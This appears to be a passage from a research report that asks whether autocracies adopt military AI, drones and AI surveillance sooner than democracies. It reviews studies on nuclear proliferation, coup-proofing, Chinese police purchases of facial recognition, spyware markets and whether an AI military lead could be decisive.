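The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The model that gives the higher ratios controls for a country's land borders, military and industrial resources, income per person and years without a nuclear programme. It also leaves out countries with smaller economies than any country that ever started a programme. With Jo and Gartzke's dates, this model gives a ratio about three times the one calculated from the raw percentages. Because the estimate depends so much on the method,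 it is a poor guide to the exact size of the effect, but personalism increased the odds in every version that Way and Weeks reported.

Way and Weeks had a good reason for using few controls. Personalist dictators get into more military disputes than other rulers, and disputes may make nuclear weapons more attractive, so controlling for disputes removes part of personalism's effect. They instead used the number of land borders as a proxy for danger from abroad, because a dictator's style of rule is unlikely to affect it. Personalism still had a clear effect when they added conventional measures of rivalry and conflict.

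But counting years of pursuit gives a lot of weight to countries that tried for decades and failed, such as Libya, whose attempt Singh and Way date from 1970 to 2003. Way and Weeks therefore also estimated the chance that a country without a programme would start one in a given year. In their simplest model, using Singh and Way's dates, that chance was 2.49 times as high for a personalist dictatorship as for other governments. This estimate is the most relevant to who moves sooner, but it is less certain because it depends on so few starts, and it missed the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance in some versions.

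### Doubts about the nuclear evidence

Studies of nuclear proliferation have few cases, and governments hide their nuclear programmes. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, recoding a few cases can change a study's findings. Singh and Way count Egypt and Libya as having pursued nuclear weapons, but not Sweden or Yugoslavia, while Jo and Gartzke do the reverse. Way and Weeks use both lists, which protects their results against errors in either one, but not against programmes that nobody has discovered.

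Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested 31 factors that earlier researchers had treated as significant causes of proliferation. He checked whether each factor kept its apparent effect when he changed the other factors in the model, and whether it helped to predict cases he had held back. Only a minority did well at explaining which countries sought nuclear weapons, and even fewer improved the predictions. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, point out that Bell also accepted that a weak correlation does not prove that a factor has no influence. They agree with much of his criticism but give more weight to whether a country's ruling coalition wants to open its economy to the world, a factor missing from his list.

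The dictator's past may also explain part of the effect. Statistical work described in Arms Control Wonk (2015) found that leaders who had taken part in a rebellion were five times as likely to pursue nuclear weapons as similar leaders who had not. A former rebel might want the bomb because he distrusts allies, regardless of the institutions around him. Many personalist dictators came to power by force, so the two explanations overlap.

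Braut-Hegghammer reports in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* that personalist dictators are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons but less likely to get them. She draws on her research into Iraq and Libya, which both tried and failed to get them. The first country to get nuclear weapons, the United States, was a democracy. Way and Weeks did not include the start of its programme in their analysis because their data begin in 1946, after it had already built and used the bomb.

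The evidence still favours Way and Weeks on the direction of the effect, because that direction stayed the same across two sets of dates and many choices of model. The evidence covers only personalist dictators, who are a minority of autocrats, and does not extend to governments run by a party or a junta.

### Why democracies want unmanned weapons too

Sauer and Schörnig (2012), in *Killer drones*, started from the observation that democracies were leading the adoption of unmanned aircraft. Of the 34 countries that the International Institute for Strategic Studies listed as owning medium or heavy drones in 2011, 24 were democracies, with Polity scores of +6 or above. More than half of the countries in Polity were democracies at the time, and democracies are richer on average, so 24 out of 34 is a fairly modest lead. Most of these countries also had no armed drones.

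Frank Sauer and Niklas Schörnig think money only partly explains why democracies acquire unmanned weapons. Even the United States has to choose what to buy, and in 2004 its army gave up the Comanche, a fast and stealthy helicopter, in favour of slower, less advanced drones. They argue that unmanned weapons suit elected governments because voters turn against a war when their own soldiers die in it, especially if they don't think the country's survival is at stake. A government can reduce the risk by hiring contractors, or by bombing from the air while local allies fight on the ground, but replacing its soldiers with machines looks even better. Drones also seemed cheaper than piloted aircraft, and precise enough to satisfy the laws of war.

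Sauer and Schörnig doubt that drones deliver all of these benefits. A single Predator or Reaper needed as many as 170 people to launch, fly and repair it and handle its images, which undermines the claim that it was cheap. But a government may buy a weapon for benefits it turns out not to have, so their doubts do not weaken the argument about motives.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons* (2016), Horowitz warned that people who consider only rich democracies such as the United States when discussing military robots may miss important trends elsewhere. An autocrat's most distinctive motive is control at home. Penn Today's *Penn Researcher Illustrates Impact of Drone Usage in Areas of Conflict* reports that China sent surveillance drones to watch protests in Xinjiang in 2014, and adds that armed drones would let a dictator use force as well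 as watch. A dictator might also hope that machines would carry out orders that soldiers would refuse.

Governments also use armed drones at home for purposes other than repression. Turkey has used them against the Kurdistan Workers' Party, Nigeria against Boko Haram, and Iraq against the Islamic State, all of which are armed groups. Prestige also matters. The 2022 study of armed drones found that governments seeking higher international status were more likely to pursue them. A government of any type might buy a few drones largely to show that it has them.

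Fuhrmann and Horowitz found both democracies and autocracies ahead of anocracies, the governments in between. This may be because democracies want to spare their soldiers and autocracies want to control their populations, while anocracies feel each pressure less strongly, but nobody has shown that this is the reason.

Sauer and Schörnig also explain how autocracies can start late and catch up. Democracies tend to have competitive civilian industries that produce new ideas, and they pay for the failed attempts. An authoritarian government can wait for a design that works, copy it and concentrate its resources on improving it. China based its first few drones on existing designs, and by 2010 it was displaying around 25 models at arms shows, some of them armed. In this account, fast copying would shorten a democracy's lead without putting an autocracy ahead.

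### Owning a weapon and using it well

A country can buy a weapon without being able to use it. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, whose work Lawfare summarises, argue that advanced drones need far more industrial and technical support than most commentators imagine. Small hobby-type drones need much less. A rich autocrat can buy some of this support from abroad, but he may have a harder problem inside his own army.

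Rulers who fear their officers often weaken or divide the armed forces to make a coup harder, a practice called coup-proofing. Saddam Hussein restricted communication even between senior officers, which, according to Way and Weeks, made it virtually impossible for Iraqi commanders to plan, coordinate their units or carry out basic training manoeuvres. In Syria, Hafez al-Assad was unwilling to promote officers from outside his own Alawite minority, which also made his army fight less well.

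In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge looks at how armies promote officers, train, arrange command and share information. She argues that an army that expects to fight a serious enemy should promote capable people, hold large and realistic exercises, let commanders make decisions and encourage them to talk to one another. Each of these practices also makes a coup easier to organise, so a ruler who fears his officers more than he fears a foreign enemy will promote loyal people, limit exercises, keep decisions to himself and prevent officers from sharing what they know.

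She compares, for example, North and South Vietnam, two poor countries with authoritarian governments and much of their history and culture in common. The North's leaders controlled the army securely through their party, so they could let it train for war and promote officers for their ability to fight. In the South, President Ngo Dinh Diem favoured loyal officers and kept commanders from gaining too much power. He survived a coup attempt in 1960 and was killed in another in 1963, and his successors also had reason to fear the army. The United States gave South Vietnam aircraft, armour and artillery, but most South Vietnamese units used them poorly. The South's 1st Division, which had capable commanders and trained more seriously, fought much better.

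The comparison shows that autocracy alone does not make an army incompetent, since North Vietnam was also an autocracy. An army's competence depends on how much the ruler fears his own officers. A ruler can also change how he treats his army. After serious defeats by Iran in 1986, Saddam relaxed some of his controls and let selected units train properly, and those units won a series of battles in 1988.

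Coup-proofing should affect some military uses of AI more than others. Software that combines reports from many units and lets junior officers act on them requires information sharing and delegation, which a ruler who fears a coup forbids. He would have less trouble with a small force of armed drones under a trusted commander, because it needs fewer people and he can keep it apart from the regular army. This is an inference from how such rulers treat conventional forces, and there is little experience with AI to test it against so far. If it is right, personalist dictators may buy military AI early but gain little from it against a capable foreign army.

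### What drones can reveal about AI

Evidence about armed drones is only a partial substitute for evidence about military AI. Researchers can count armed drones, and it is usually clear whether a country has any. AI, which Horowitz likened to electricity, is harder to count. Nearly every army may soon use some of it, so recording only whether an army has AI would miss most of what matters. Researchers would also need to know what the system does, how many units use it and whether their commanders rely on it.

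The markets for drones and military AI also differ. A government could buy a finished drone from China without having the industry to make one. It can download some AI models for free, but it may need imported chips to run them and its own military data to adapt them. Chinese drone exports helped non-democracies get ahead, but if the United States denies chips to certain autocracies, that could hold them back. The drone result is therefore mainly evidence that exporters can change which governments get a weapon, and how soon. It should not be used to predict that autocracies will adopt military AI sooner.

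Most of the autocracies that acquired armed drones in the 2010s bought them from abroad. The drones helped them against insurgents or weaker neighbours, but Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, judged that they would rarely win wars between states because air defences could shoot them down. That judgement predates the use of small drones in enormous numbers by Ukraine and Russia, so it applies best to the larger models that China was exporting. A country seeking a decisive advantage from AI would have to be ahead of the leading developers, and knowing which governments buy exported weapons soonest does little to predict which country that will be.

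## Authoritarian governments and AI surveillance

Many autocrats have more to fear from their own people than from a foreign army. AI that can recognize faces in a crowd or estimate who is likely to join a protest should therefore appeal to them more than most weapons, and it is the kind of AI they should be most likely to adopt before democracies do. China's police bought it early and in large quantities, and the best study of those purchases suggests that it helped them contain unrest. Worldwide, though, autocracies have not been clearly ahead of democracies in adopting it.

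### Which governments have it

*The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, Steven Feldstein's 2019 report for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, contains the best-known early count of governments using AI surveillance. Of the 176 countries it covered, at least 75 used facial recognition, AI-assisted policing or "smart city" platforms, which combine cameras and sensors across a city. Democracy Digest reports that 51 per cent of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37 per cent of closed autocracies, which hold no real multiparty elections. The figure was 41 per cent for both weaker democracies and autocracies that do hold such elections.

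Feldstein concluded that regime type was a poor predictor of which countries would adopt AI surveillance. Military spending was a better predictor, since 40 of the 50 biggest spenders had the technology, compared with 35 of the other 126 countries (28 per cent). But he ranked countries by total spending, so the top 50 are mostly big economies, which can afford both large militaries and surveillance systems.

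The index is weak evidence of how eager any government was to use AI surveillance. A country with a few scanners at an airport counted the same as one that watched every street, and Feldstein did not try to separate lawful uses from abusive ones. He also had to rely on published sources, which are more plentiful in a democracy with public tenders and a free press than in a closed autocracy.

Three years later he wrote the lead essay for *The Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance*, a report from the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation that Congress funds to support democratic groups abroad. According to the report's executive summary (2022), slightly more democracies than autocracies had the technology by then. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden that classifies governments, counted about ninety of each at the time, so the rates of adoption must have been close.

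### Who buys from abroad, and from whom

A yes-or-no index can't show how much each government buys. Beraja, Kao and colleagues came closer to measuring this in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025) by counting international sales. They started from the 1,300 sources in Feldstein's bibliography, 313 of which described an export deal. They then searched the websites and press coverage of the firms involved, and of 2,878 surveillance companies in a financial database. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Sellers from other countries made the remaining 72 per cent.

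The economists compared buyers by dividing the hundred largest economies at a Polity score of 7. This puts Russia in the same group as China, along with some countries that other researchers would call democracies. The table shows the average number of import deals per country.

| Import deals per country, 2008–2021 | 48 strong democracies | 52 autocracies and weak democracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
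| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies thus made more than twice as many deals to import surveillance AI. Yet the paper's summary describes autocracies and weak democracies as "more likely to import" it. Both statements are correct because the summary's claim adjusts for wealth and compares imports of surveillance AI with imports of other advanced goods.

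Wealth matters because the typical strong democracy in the sample has an economy about three times as large as the typical country in the other group, and larger economies import more of nearly everything. For every pair of countries, the economists therefore recorded whether one sold surveillance AI to the other, and whether it sold other frontier technologies such as robots and genomic products. They adjusted for the size of both economies and the distance between them. Even after that, autocracies and weak democracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than strong democracies to buy a given frontier technology from a given exporter. For surveillance AI, the model moves this gap by 3.3 points in their favour:

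−3.8 + 3.3 = −0.5 percentage points

They were therefore about as likely as strong democracies of similar size to import surveillance AI, and perhaps slightly less. "More likely" here means more likely than their other technology purchases would suggest. A preference for surveillance could explain this, but so could having less use for other technology. A country needs advanced factories before it has much use for industrial robots, whereas any city can put up cameras.

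The result for China as a seller is stronger. China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a comparable strong democracy, but it sold other frontier technologies to both groups about equally. American exporters showed no such difference, and Chinese foreign aid did not explain China's. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced limits on surveillance AI sales, but the first of these dates from 2018, and China's pattern was similar, though weaker, before then. Beraja and colleagues could not tell whether Beijing subsidises the sales or whether buyers prefer products that Chinese police have already tried. The same question remains open for China's drone exports.

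Some evidence suggests that autocracies and weak democracies buy surveillance AI in response to unrest. In a year when one of these countries had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, it was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import surveillance AI from China. Strong democracies did not react this way, and unrest did not raise imports of other frontier technologies. But the estimates are of borderline statistical significance, and yearly data can't show whether a government signed the contract before or after the protests began.

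The paper's boldest suggestion is that these imports help autocracies last. Of the 21 countries that bought an above-median amount of Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest, 1 later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the other 23. If the imports made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance nearly one time in five. The quality of elections also declined where unrest coincided with imports from China. It declined by a similar amount where the imports came from the United States, although that estimate is less certain. The economists don't claim that the technology caused the decline.

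Trade data also omit what a government buys from domestic companies. China's police get their facial recognition from Chinese firms, so none of their purchases appear among the 1,636 deals. The same is true of American police forces that buy from American companies.

### Commercial spyware

Autocracies are further ahead in buying spyware, software that secretly takes over a phone and reads what is on it. In *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (2023), Feldstein and Brian Kot counted 74 governments that had bought spyware, or tools for extracting data from seized phones, from private companies since 2011. Of these, 44 were autocracies and 30 were democracies. Based on V-Dem's count of each regime type, that is about half of all autocracies and about a third of all democracies.

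Spyware is a poor stand-in for AI because much of it contains none, but it helps show what the governments wanted. A city can use smart cameras to manage traffic, whereas spyware targets particular people, and buyers have repeatedly used it against journalists and opposition politicians. The difference may still partly reflect which governments need to buy spyware. The United States and a few other rich democracies have agencies that write their own tools, so a list of commercial customers leaves them out.

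Of the 74 governments, 56 had bought from firms based in or connected to Israel, which is a democracy. An autocracy can get this kind of surveillance without a strong technology industry of its own or help from China.

### What Chinese police bought after unrest

The strongest evidence on whether surveillance AI works comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), an earlier study by the same four economists. Beraja, Kao and colleagues examined whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest, whether it reduces later unrest, and whether the contracts help the companies that win them.

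The economists searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition AI. They found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. One contract, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people. To measure unrest, they used GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports around the world. It listed 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They then compared unrest and purchases in each quarter across China's prefectures. A prefecture is an administrative area below the province, usually a city and its surroundings.

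Police bought more AI in the quarter after unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, or about 18 more events in a quarter, purchases were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. The average prefecture had 2.4 events a quarter, so this compares an ordinary place with an exceptionally turbulent one.

This correlation could be misleading. A fast-growing city may have more protests over land and wages and also a richer police force, which would buy AI regardless of the protests. The economists controlled for local income, population and government revenue, but they could not control for everything. They therefore used an instrumental variable, something that changes the amount of unrest by chance and has no other reason to affect what the police buy. They chose the weather, which can keep people at home or bring them out.

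Suppose that two groups of cities are alike except for their luck with the weather. The group with clear skies has two more protests per city, and in the next quarter its police sign one more contract per city. If the weather can affect contracts only by way of the protests, then

effect of one protest = extra contracts ÷ extra protests = 1 ÷ 2 = half a contract

Economic growth can't explain the extra contract, because growth doesn't affect the weather. The method fails if the weather affects the police budget in some way other than through protests. A flood, for instance, might stop a protest and also drain the city's budget. In the real study, adjusting for local income and revenue made almost no difference, which makes such an effect less likely.

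When the economists used weather as an instrument for unrest, the estimated effect of unrest on purchases rose from about 0.2 standard deviations to between 0.35 and 0.38. The higher estimate needs some caution. An algorithm chose the predictors of local unrest from 18 weather measurements, combined with one another and with whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China that day. Thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere was among the most useful predictors. Weather by itself did not predict local unrest strongly, so the method depends on how local weather changes a prefecture's response to wider unrest. The result also varied with how the algorithm randomly split the data. The median estimate over a hundred splits was 0.24, close to the simple correlation. The evidence that unrest leads to purchases is good, but the effect is probably nearer to 0.2 than to 0.4.

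Changes in police purchasing and hiring also make it unlikely that police forces bought AI only for show. After unrest, they bought more high-resolution cameras, which facial recognition needs. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits took desk jobs.

### Whether it reduced unrest

Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as though the technology causes protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this by returning to the weather. They asked whether conditions that usually bring people onto the streets had less effect in prefectures where the police already owned more AI. Their main estimate was

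effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × (police AI already bought)

where the amount of AI is in standard deviations above or below the average. A prefecture with an average amount gets 0.92. One standard deviation more AI brings this down to 0.69, which is a quarter less. In prefectures whose police had bought both AI and large numbers of cameras, the reduction was at least half.

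Two comparisons support the result. Cameras without facial recognition did not suppress unrest, and AI bought by hospitals, schools and state banks had no clear effect on it. The second finding counts against the possibility that well-run cities simply have more technology and fewer protests.

AI mattered mainly when conditions favoured unrest. In average weather, one standard deviation more AI went with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, and in two of the four versions of the calculation this could easily have been chance. In the main version, the reduction of a quarter is right at the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. It is somewhat clearer after adjusting for population.

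The measure of unrest is also open to doubt. Only a quarter of the events were protests. The rest were demands and threats, and a threat could be as mild as talk of a boycott. All the events came from news reports, so if police forces that bought AI also became better at keeping protests out of the news, the count would fall even if unrest did not. The economists reply that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and that their figures closely match event counts from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster. They also got similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably don't treat alike. These are good answers for the years they studied, but they would need checking again for any period of tighter censorship.

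The data end in 2020. In 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions in view of surveillance cameras. The New York Times reported that police afterwards used faces and phone-location data to find people who had taken part. Surveillance did not prevent the biggest wave of street protest in years. It may have discouraged a second one, but nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of it.

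### Whether police contracts lead to better AI

Many economists have expected autocracies to be bad at innovation, partly because the ruler may take everything from an inventor who gets rich. AI might be an exception, because companies need data to train it and the police have plenty. A firm that wins a police contract may gain access to video of millions of people, and it can also use what it learns from that video in products for shops or offices.

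To test this, Beraja and colleagues looked at companies whose first government contract came from police in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. They call these contracts "politically motivated", but acknowledge that they can't observe the motive. Chinese firms must register new software with the government, so the economists could count each company's products before and after the contract. Beforehand, the winners were not developing software faster than other firms. Two years after the contract, they had produced about ten more products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About five of the ten were for commercial customers.

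The contracts also roughly tripled the likelihood that a company would start exporting, compared with companies that had won contracts from other public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. However, this result depends on only a handful of companies, because only about 1 per cent of the firms with such a police contract exported anything between 2014 and 2021. The calculation also gives more weight to companies with many subsidiaries.

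A count of registered products doesn't measure their quality, and the economists describe most of them as small inventions. The split between government and commercial software is also rough, because the machine-learning model they used to sort the products by customer was right about 72 per cent of the time. They found no sign that the contracts held back facial-recognition firms that didn't get one, but they couldn't check whether the work drew talent and money away from other kinds of AI.

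The boost does not seem to depend on repression. Police contracts from calmer prefectures also led companies to write more commercial software, though the increase was perhaps somewhat smaller. The economists draw a parallel with DARPA in the United States. An elected government that gave companies the same data and money might well get similar results, although its courts and voters would be more likely to object.

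Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI and autocracy can strengthen each other. The regime buys AI to control unrest, the purchases lead to better AI, and the better AI makes the regime more secure. They don't claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI, or its success in AI mainly to repression. They add that the cycle could break down if other state practices, such as seizing businesses, did enough damage to innovation.

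The study covers one technology in one country, and China is unusual because it has an exceptionally capable state and some of the world's best facial-recognition companies. An autocracy that imports its cameras might get the first half of the cycle, but it would have no industry of its own for the second half to strengthen.

### What frightened people hide from a ruler

A ruler can use cameras to identify the people in a square, but not to learn what everyone else thinks. Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more people fear a ruler, the more of them will claim to support him, and the less he can learn from what they say. Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), used the same idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the governments they overthrew. Millions of Eastern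 Europeans had hidden their opinions until they saw others express theirs.

AI could make the problem worse, because a model learns from what people say and do in public. Suppose that 40 per cent of a city opposes the government but only 2 per cent dare to show it. A model trained on public posts will learn to recognise the 2 per cent, who are probably unusual in other ways too, and will class most of the other opponents as loyal. In his working paper *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, the political scientist Eddie Yang tested a version of this with data on Chinese censorship. He found that the more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurately AI identified the posts that censors would want to remove.

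Preventing protests can also deprive a ruler of information. Beraja and colleagues note that some researchers think China's central government benefits from news of local protests because it reveals problems that local officials would rather hide. If facial recognition prevents a protest against a corrupt mayor, the mayor may benefit most.

However, the objection applies only to some uses. Fear doesn't spoil the data for facial recognition, which the police in *AI-tocracy* were buying, because people's faces identify them whether or not they are afraid. The same is largely true of number plates and phone locations. Hidden opinions do the most damage when the state tries to predict loyalty or future dissent. Yang also found that adding data from outside China, where people speak more freely, partly solves this problem. Chinese developers can collect such data from the open internet.

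### Language models in censorship and policing

None of the studies above covers language models, which can read text for its meaning. Earlier censorship software relied heavily on lists of forbidden words, which Chinese internet users became good at evading with puns and historical allusions. A language model is more likely to recognise these, and it can read far more posts than human censors could.

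In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model to sort. The model's instructions were to flag material about politics, social life and the military, including political satire. The examples included complaints about corrupt police officers and rural poverty. The newest entries were from December 2024. The leak did not show who had built the system or whether anyone was using it.

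Some people making similar plans have used ChatGPT. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of journeys by Uyghurs. *The Party's AI*, published that December by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, described Chinese work on language models in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, partly to monitor their speakers' opinions. It also described the spread of AI tools through China's police, courts and prisons.

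These reports come from a leak, a company's list of banned users, and a think tank that is highly critical of Beijing. Together they make it likely that Chinese agencies started trying out language models within a couple of years of ChatGPT's release. They are much weaker evidence that the models had an effect, since none of them measures whether dissent fell or whether the police caught more of the people they were looking for. The estimates from the facial-recognition study don't apply to language models, because reading a message and identifying a face are different tasks.

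Language models may also ease the shortage of honest opinion, if people tell a chatbot things they wouldn't post in public. But that would last only as long as people thought the conversation was private.

### Six systems in democracies and autocracies

The counts at the start of this section treat surveillance in a democracy and in an autocracy as the same thing. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) follows six government surveillance systems from conception to current use, using official documents, audits, leaks and news reports. It looks for features that could help a government coerce people or avoid being held to account.

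| System | Place | What it does | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads number plates for police, businesses and residents' associations | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Help police pick out suspects in public | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Flagged welfare applications for possible fraud | City shut it down |
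| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Identified suspected militants as targets | Reportedly out of use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combines personal data to pick out people for police | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow | Takes metro payments by facial recognition, and police use it too | Expanding |

Sania and colleagues found troubling features in all six systems, though they had expected sharp differences by regime type. The two autocratic systems pool data that citizens gave to the state for other purposes. Moscow presented Sfera as a convenience for passengers, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. They arrested some former protesters before public holidays, when no protest had begun. In the United States the danger is that nobody is clearly responsible. Police have to log a reason for each search of Flock's data, but the reasons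 are often too vague to audit, and informal sharing has let federal agencies get around state laws. Israeli analysts were supposed to check each name that Lavender produced, but investigative reports found that they spent about 20 seconds on each one, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

This is good evidence that elected governments can build and misuse such systems, but it doesn't show that regime type makes no difference. Sania and colleagues picked six cases from publicly available material in English. They looked for features that enable abuse and left features that restrain it to later work. They also set aside the scale and impact of each system, so a welfare programme that a city cancelled counts as much as a system that has helped officials detain Uyghurs in large numbers.

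These cases suggest that democracies are better at finding and correcting mistakes, at least at home. Outside experts evaluated only the Dutch and British systems. Amsterdam published the results of its SlimmeCheck pilot and dropped the system after finding that it was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants and performed worse than the existing process. Nobody has published test results for the Xinjiang platform. Israel is a democracy, but Lavender had weaker checks than the Dutch and British systems, perhaps because it was a secret military system and the people it targeted could not vote in Israel.

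The Xinjiang platform is also less advanced than its reputation. It draws on facial recognition, medical and location data, phone use and records of second-hand car sales. But investigators found that it used simple rules, with no machine learning, to flag people for detention, and that donating to a mosque could be one of the grounds. Better AI might make the system more accurate, but its reach comes from the amount of data it collects and from officials' power to detain people on almost any pretext.

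## What would make a military advantage from AI decisive

The systems in Xinjiang and Moscow work against people who are already under the state's control. A foreign government has an army and may have allies and nuclear weapons, so a lead big enough to crush a protest movement might achieve very little against it. The argument's second premise is that AI could give one country a big enough lead to overcome even these defenses.

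People often call a military advantage decisive when it is not. An army can have a useful advantage and still fail to win, or win its battles and still not get what it went to war for.

| What the lead gives its holder | Test | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A useful edge | The holder loses less or wins more often, but its rival can still deny it victory | Ukraine's AI-assisted drone navigation |
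| Battlefield victory without political control | The rival's organised forces cannot stop the holder, but people do not obey it afterwards | The United States in Iraq after 2003 |
| A decisive advantage | The rival uses everything it has, including any nuclear weapons and guerrilla war, and still has to give in | The Allies over Germany in May 1945 |

A coalition took more than five years to defeat Germany in the Second World War, and no single weapon accounted for the victory. The claim about AI is that this one technology could quickly put a single country in the position that coalition reached.

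Whether a lead is decisive also depends on the rival and on what the leading country demands. A lead that would be decisive against an outdated army may be only a useful edge against Russia, and a government that would never accept foreign rule may still give up a disputed island. The leading country also needs to know that it has the advantage before the advantage disappears, because attacking without knowing whether the attack would work is at best a gamble.

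### Four ways AI could be decisive

Cyberattacks have rarely had broad or lasting effects, though Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an attacker using AI to disable a country through its computers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) gives three reasons why past attacks had limited effects: attackers could not predict the effects with confidence, secrecy rules got in their way, and they never had enough experts. He expects AI agents, which pursue goals with some autonomy, to relieve mainly the shortage of experts. To be decisive, an attack would also need predictable effects on networks where the attacker had never tested it, and the damage would have to outlast the target's ability to repair it or hit back.

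AI might also find a rival's hidden nuclear weapons by combining satellite images, sonar and intercepted signals to locate submarines and missile trucks. The attacker would then have to destroy nearly all of them within minutes, on the first attempt, and stop any missiles the rest launched.

Autonomous weapons could let a country fight with far more machines than it has trained operators. Burdette and colleagues (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a report from the research institute RAND, advise the American military to look for ways to use AI in large numbers of weapons. ScienceBlog describes a case from the report in which 950 cheap drones beat a smaller number of better ones, according to a mathematical model from the First World War. The best-known model of that period is Frederick Lanchester's square law:

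fighting strength = effectiveness of each unit × (number of units)²

Under this law, a force of 300 drones would need drones about ten times as effective to match a force of 950, because (950 ÷ 300)² is about 10. The law assumes that every drone can attack any opposing drone, which favours the larger force. For autonomous weapons to be decisive, they would have to keep working under jamming, and the leader would have to build and replace them faster than its rivals could, because a country with better algorithms could still lose to one that produces more weapons.

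The fourth possibility is that AI speeds up research so much that a small lead grows. Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects this to favour whichever country is ahead, but also points to a limit called Amdahl's law in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* Speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take most of the time. If a weapon needs six years of design and analysis and four years of building and testing, AI that makes the design work ten times faster cuts the total from 10 years to 4.6. Even infinitely fast design would leave four years. For faster research to be decisive, the leader would have to turn its discoveries into working weapons before rivals copied, stole or countered them.

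Some models of an AI race assume that the winner's advantage will be decisive. They usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the country that gets AGI second ends up with a payoff of about zero, because the winner dominates it in every field. The paper's conclusion that deterrence fails in such a race depends on this assumption, so it isn't evidence that the advantage would be decisive.

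### Weisiger's case against

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AGI would give an army real advantages but not easy victories. He asks what an army could do with a machine that decided better and faster than people, and does not try to predict whether anyone will build AGI.

Weisiger argues that better decisions help less than one might expect, because enemies learn to be unpredictable. Suppose a defender has one reserve division and two roads to guard, and tosses a coin to choose between them. If the attacker must commit itself before it can see the result, even a perfect strategist will find the road unguarded only half the time. When Germany conquered France in 1940, it deceived the French and British about where its main attack would come. If they had realised sooner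 and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and surrounded the German army. An AGI might have identified the best gamble available to Germany, but it would not have removed the risk. Weisiger also expects a newly deployed AGI to have blind spots, which a determined enemy would look for.

Attackers would still suffer heavy losses breaking through prepared defences, even if an AGI found the way through that kept those losses lowest. Modern firepower destroys troops who gather in one place, so defenders spread out, hide and give up ground slowly while they bring up reserves. Weisiger thinks cyberwar offers the most scope for superior intelligence, but defenders already disconnect some critical systems from outside networks (air-gapping), and he sees no reliable way for an AGI to get around that.

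The advantage from speed is also limited. An AGI could coordinate a swarm of drones faster than any human staff, but whatever gives one side an advantage becomes the other side's main target. Ukraine and Russia have countered each other's drones with targeted jamming and simple netting. An army that relied on AGI would lose machines constantly, and its factories' output would limit how long it could keep fighting.

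Weisiger thinks nuclear weapons would still protect the core interests of countries that have them. They are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and one that gets through can do intolerable damage. He finds it almost impossible to imagine a rational government attempting a disarming strike under those conditions.

Finally, conquest does not bring obedience. The United States had more than enough military power to conquer Afghanistan and Iraq, but could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger doubts that AI could write messages good enough to persuade people to act against their core interests, and people who suspected that an occupier's messages came from an AGI might resist more. He also doubts that even a nuclear monopoly, such as the United States had after 1945, would settle everyday disputes.

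He concludes that the first country with a military AGI would gain less than many people expect, and that the pursuit of AGI will be destabilising only if leaders believe the more dramatic forecasts. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry that belief in one such forecast, an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage, could drive an all-out race that endangers the United States.

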